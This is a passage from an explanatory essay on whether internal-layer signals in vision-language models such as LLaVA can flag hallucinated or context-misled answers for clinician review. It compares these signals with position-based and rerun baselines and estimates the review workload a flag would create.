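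Li and colleagues open their paper with a similar example, in which a radiologist's preliminary notes contain an error, but they didn't test their method on medical images. CALRD's signals look promising as a warning, because in LLaVA-1.6, wrong answers to questions with false passages tended to follow a confident middle-layer answer that faded in later layers. But Li and colleagues used these signals to change answers, not to choose which ones a person should review.

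Work on detecting hallucinations in captions gives reasons for caution. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven signals on six models and compared them with a rule that ignores the image and treats objects as more likely to be hallucinated the later they appear in the caption. The rule's average AUC was 0.80, and the best signal reached 0.81.

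Two of the strongest attention-based signals depended largely on a word's position in the caption. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they worked almost as well when the researchers kept the caption but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, false objects appeared earlier and both signals fell almost to chance. A signal that applies the logit lens to the image positions depended much less on word position. It fell to chance or below with the blank image, as a signal that uses the photograph should.

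A classifier that combined all seven signals with word position had an average precision of 0.71 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.51 for position alone. But Chen and colleagues didn't test disagreement between layers, and they used everyday photographs. So neither study shows how well such a flag would work when a clinician's note contradicts a scan.

A clinical test should compare the layer-based flag with a simpler one that runs the model with and without the note and sends the case for review if the answers differ. The simpler flag requires a second run but also works with closed models. The layer-based flag would need to catch more errors than the simpler one for the same number of reviews. It would probably miss cases where the model never encoded the abnormality, because the middle and late layers could then agree on the wrong answer.

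The test should also measure how much review work a flag creates. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about scans and gets 50 wrong. A flag that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly marks 10% of the correct answers would send 135 cases for review, of which 40 would be real errors. The other 10 errors would go unflagged, and clinicians might check those answers less carefully as a result.
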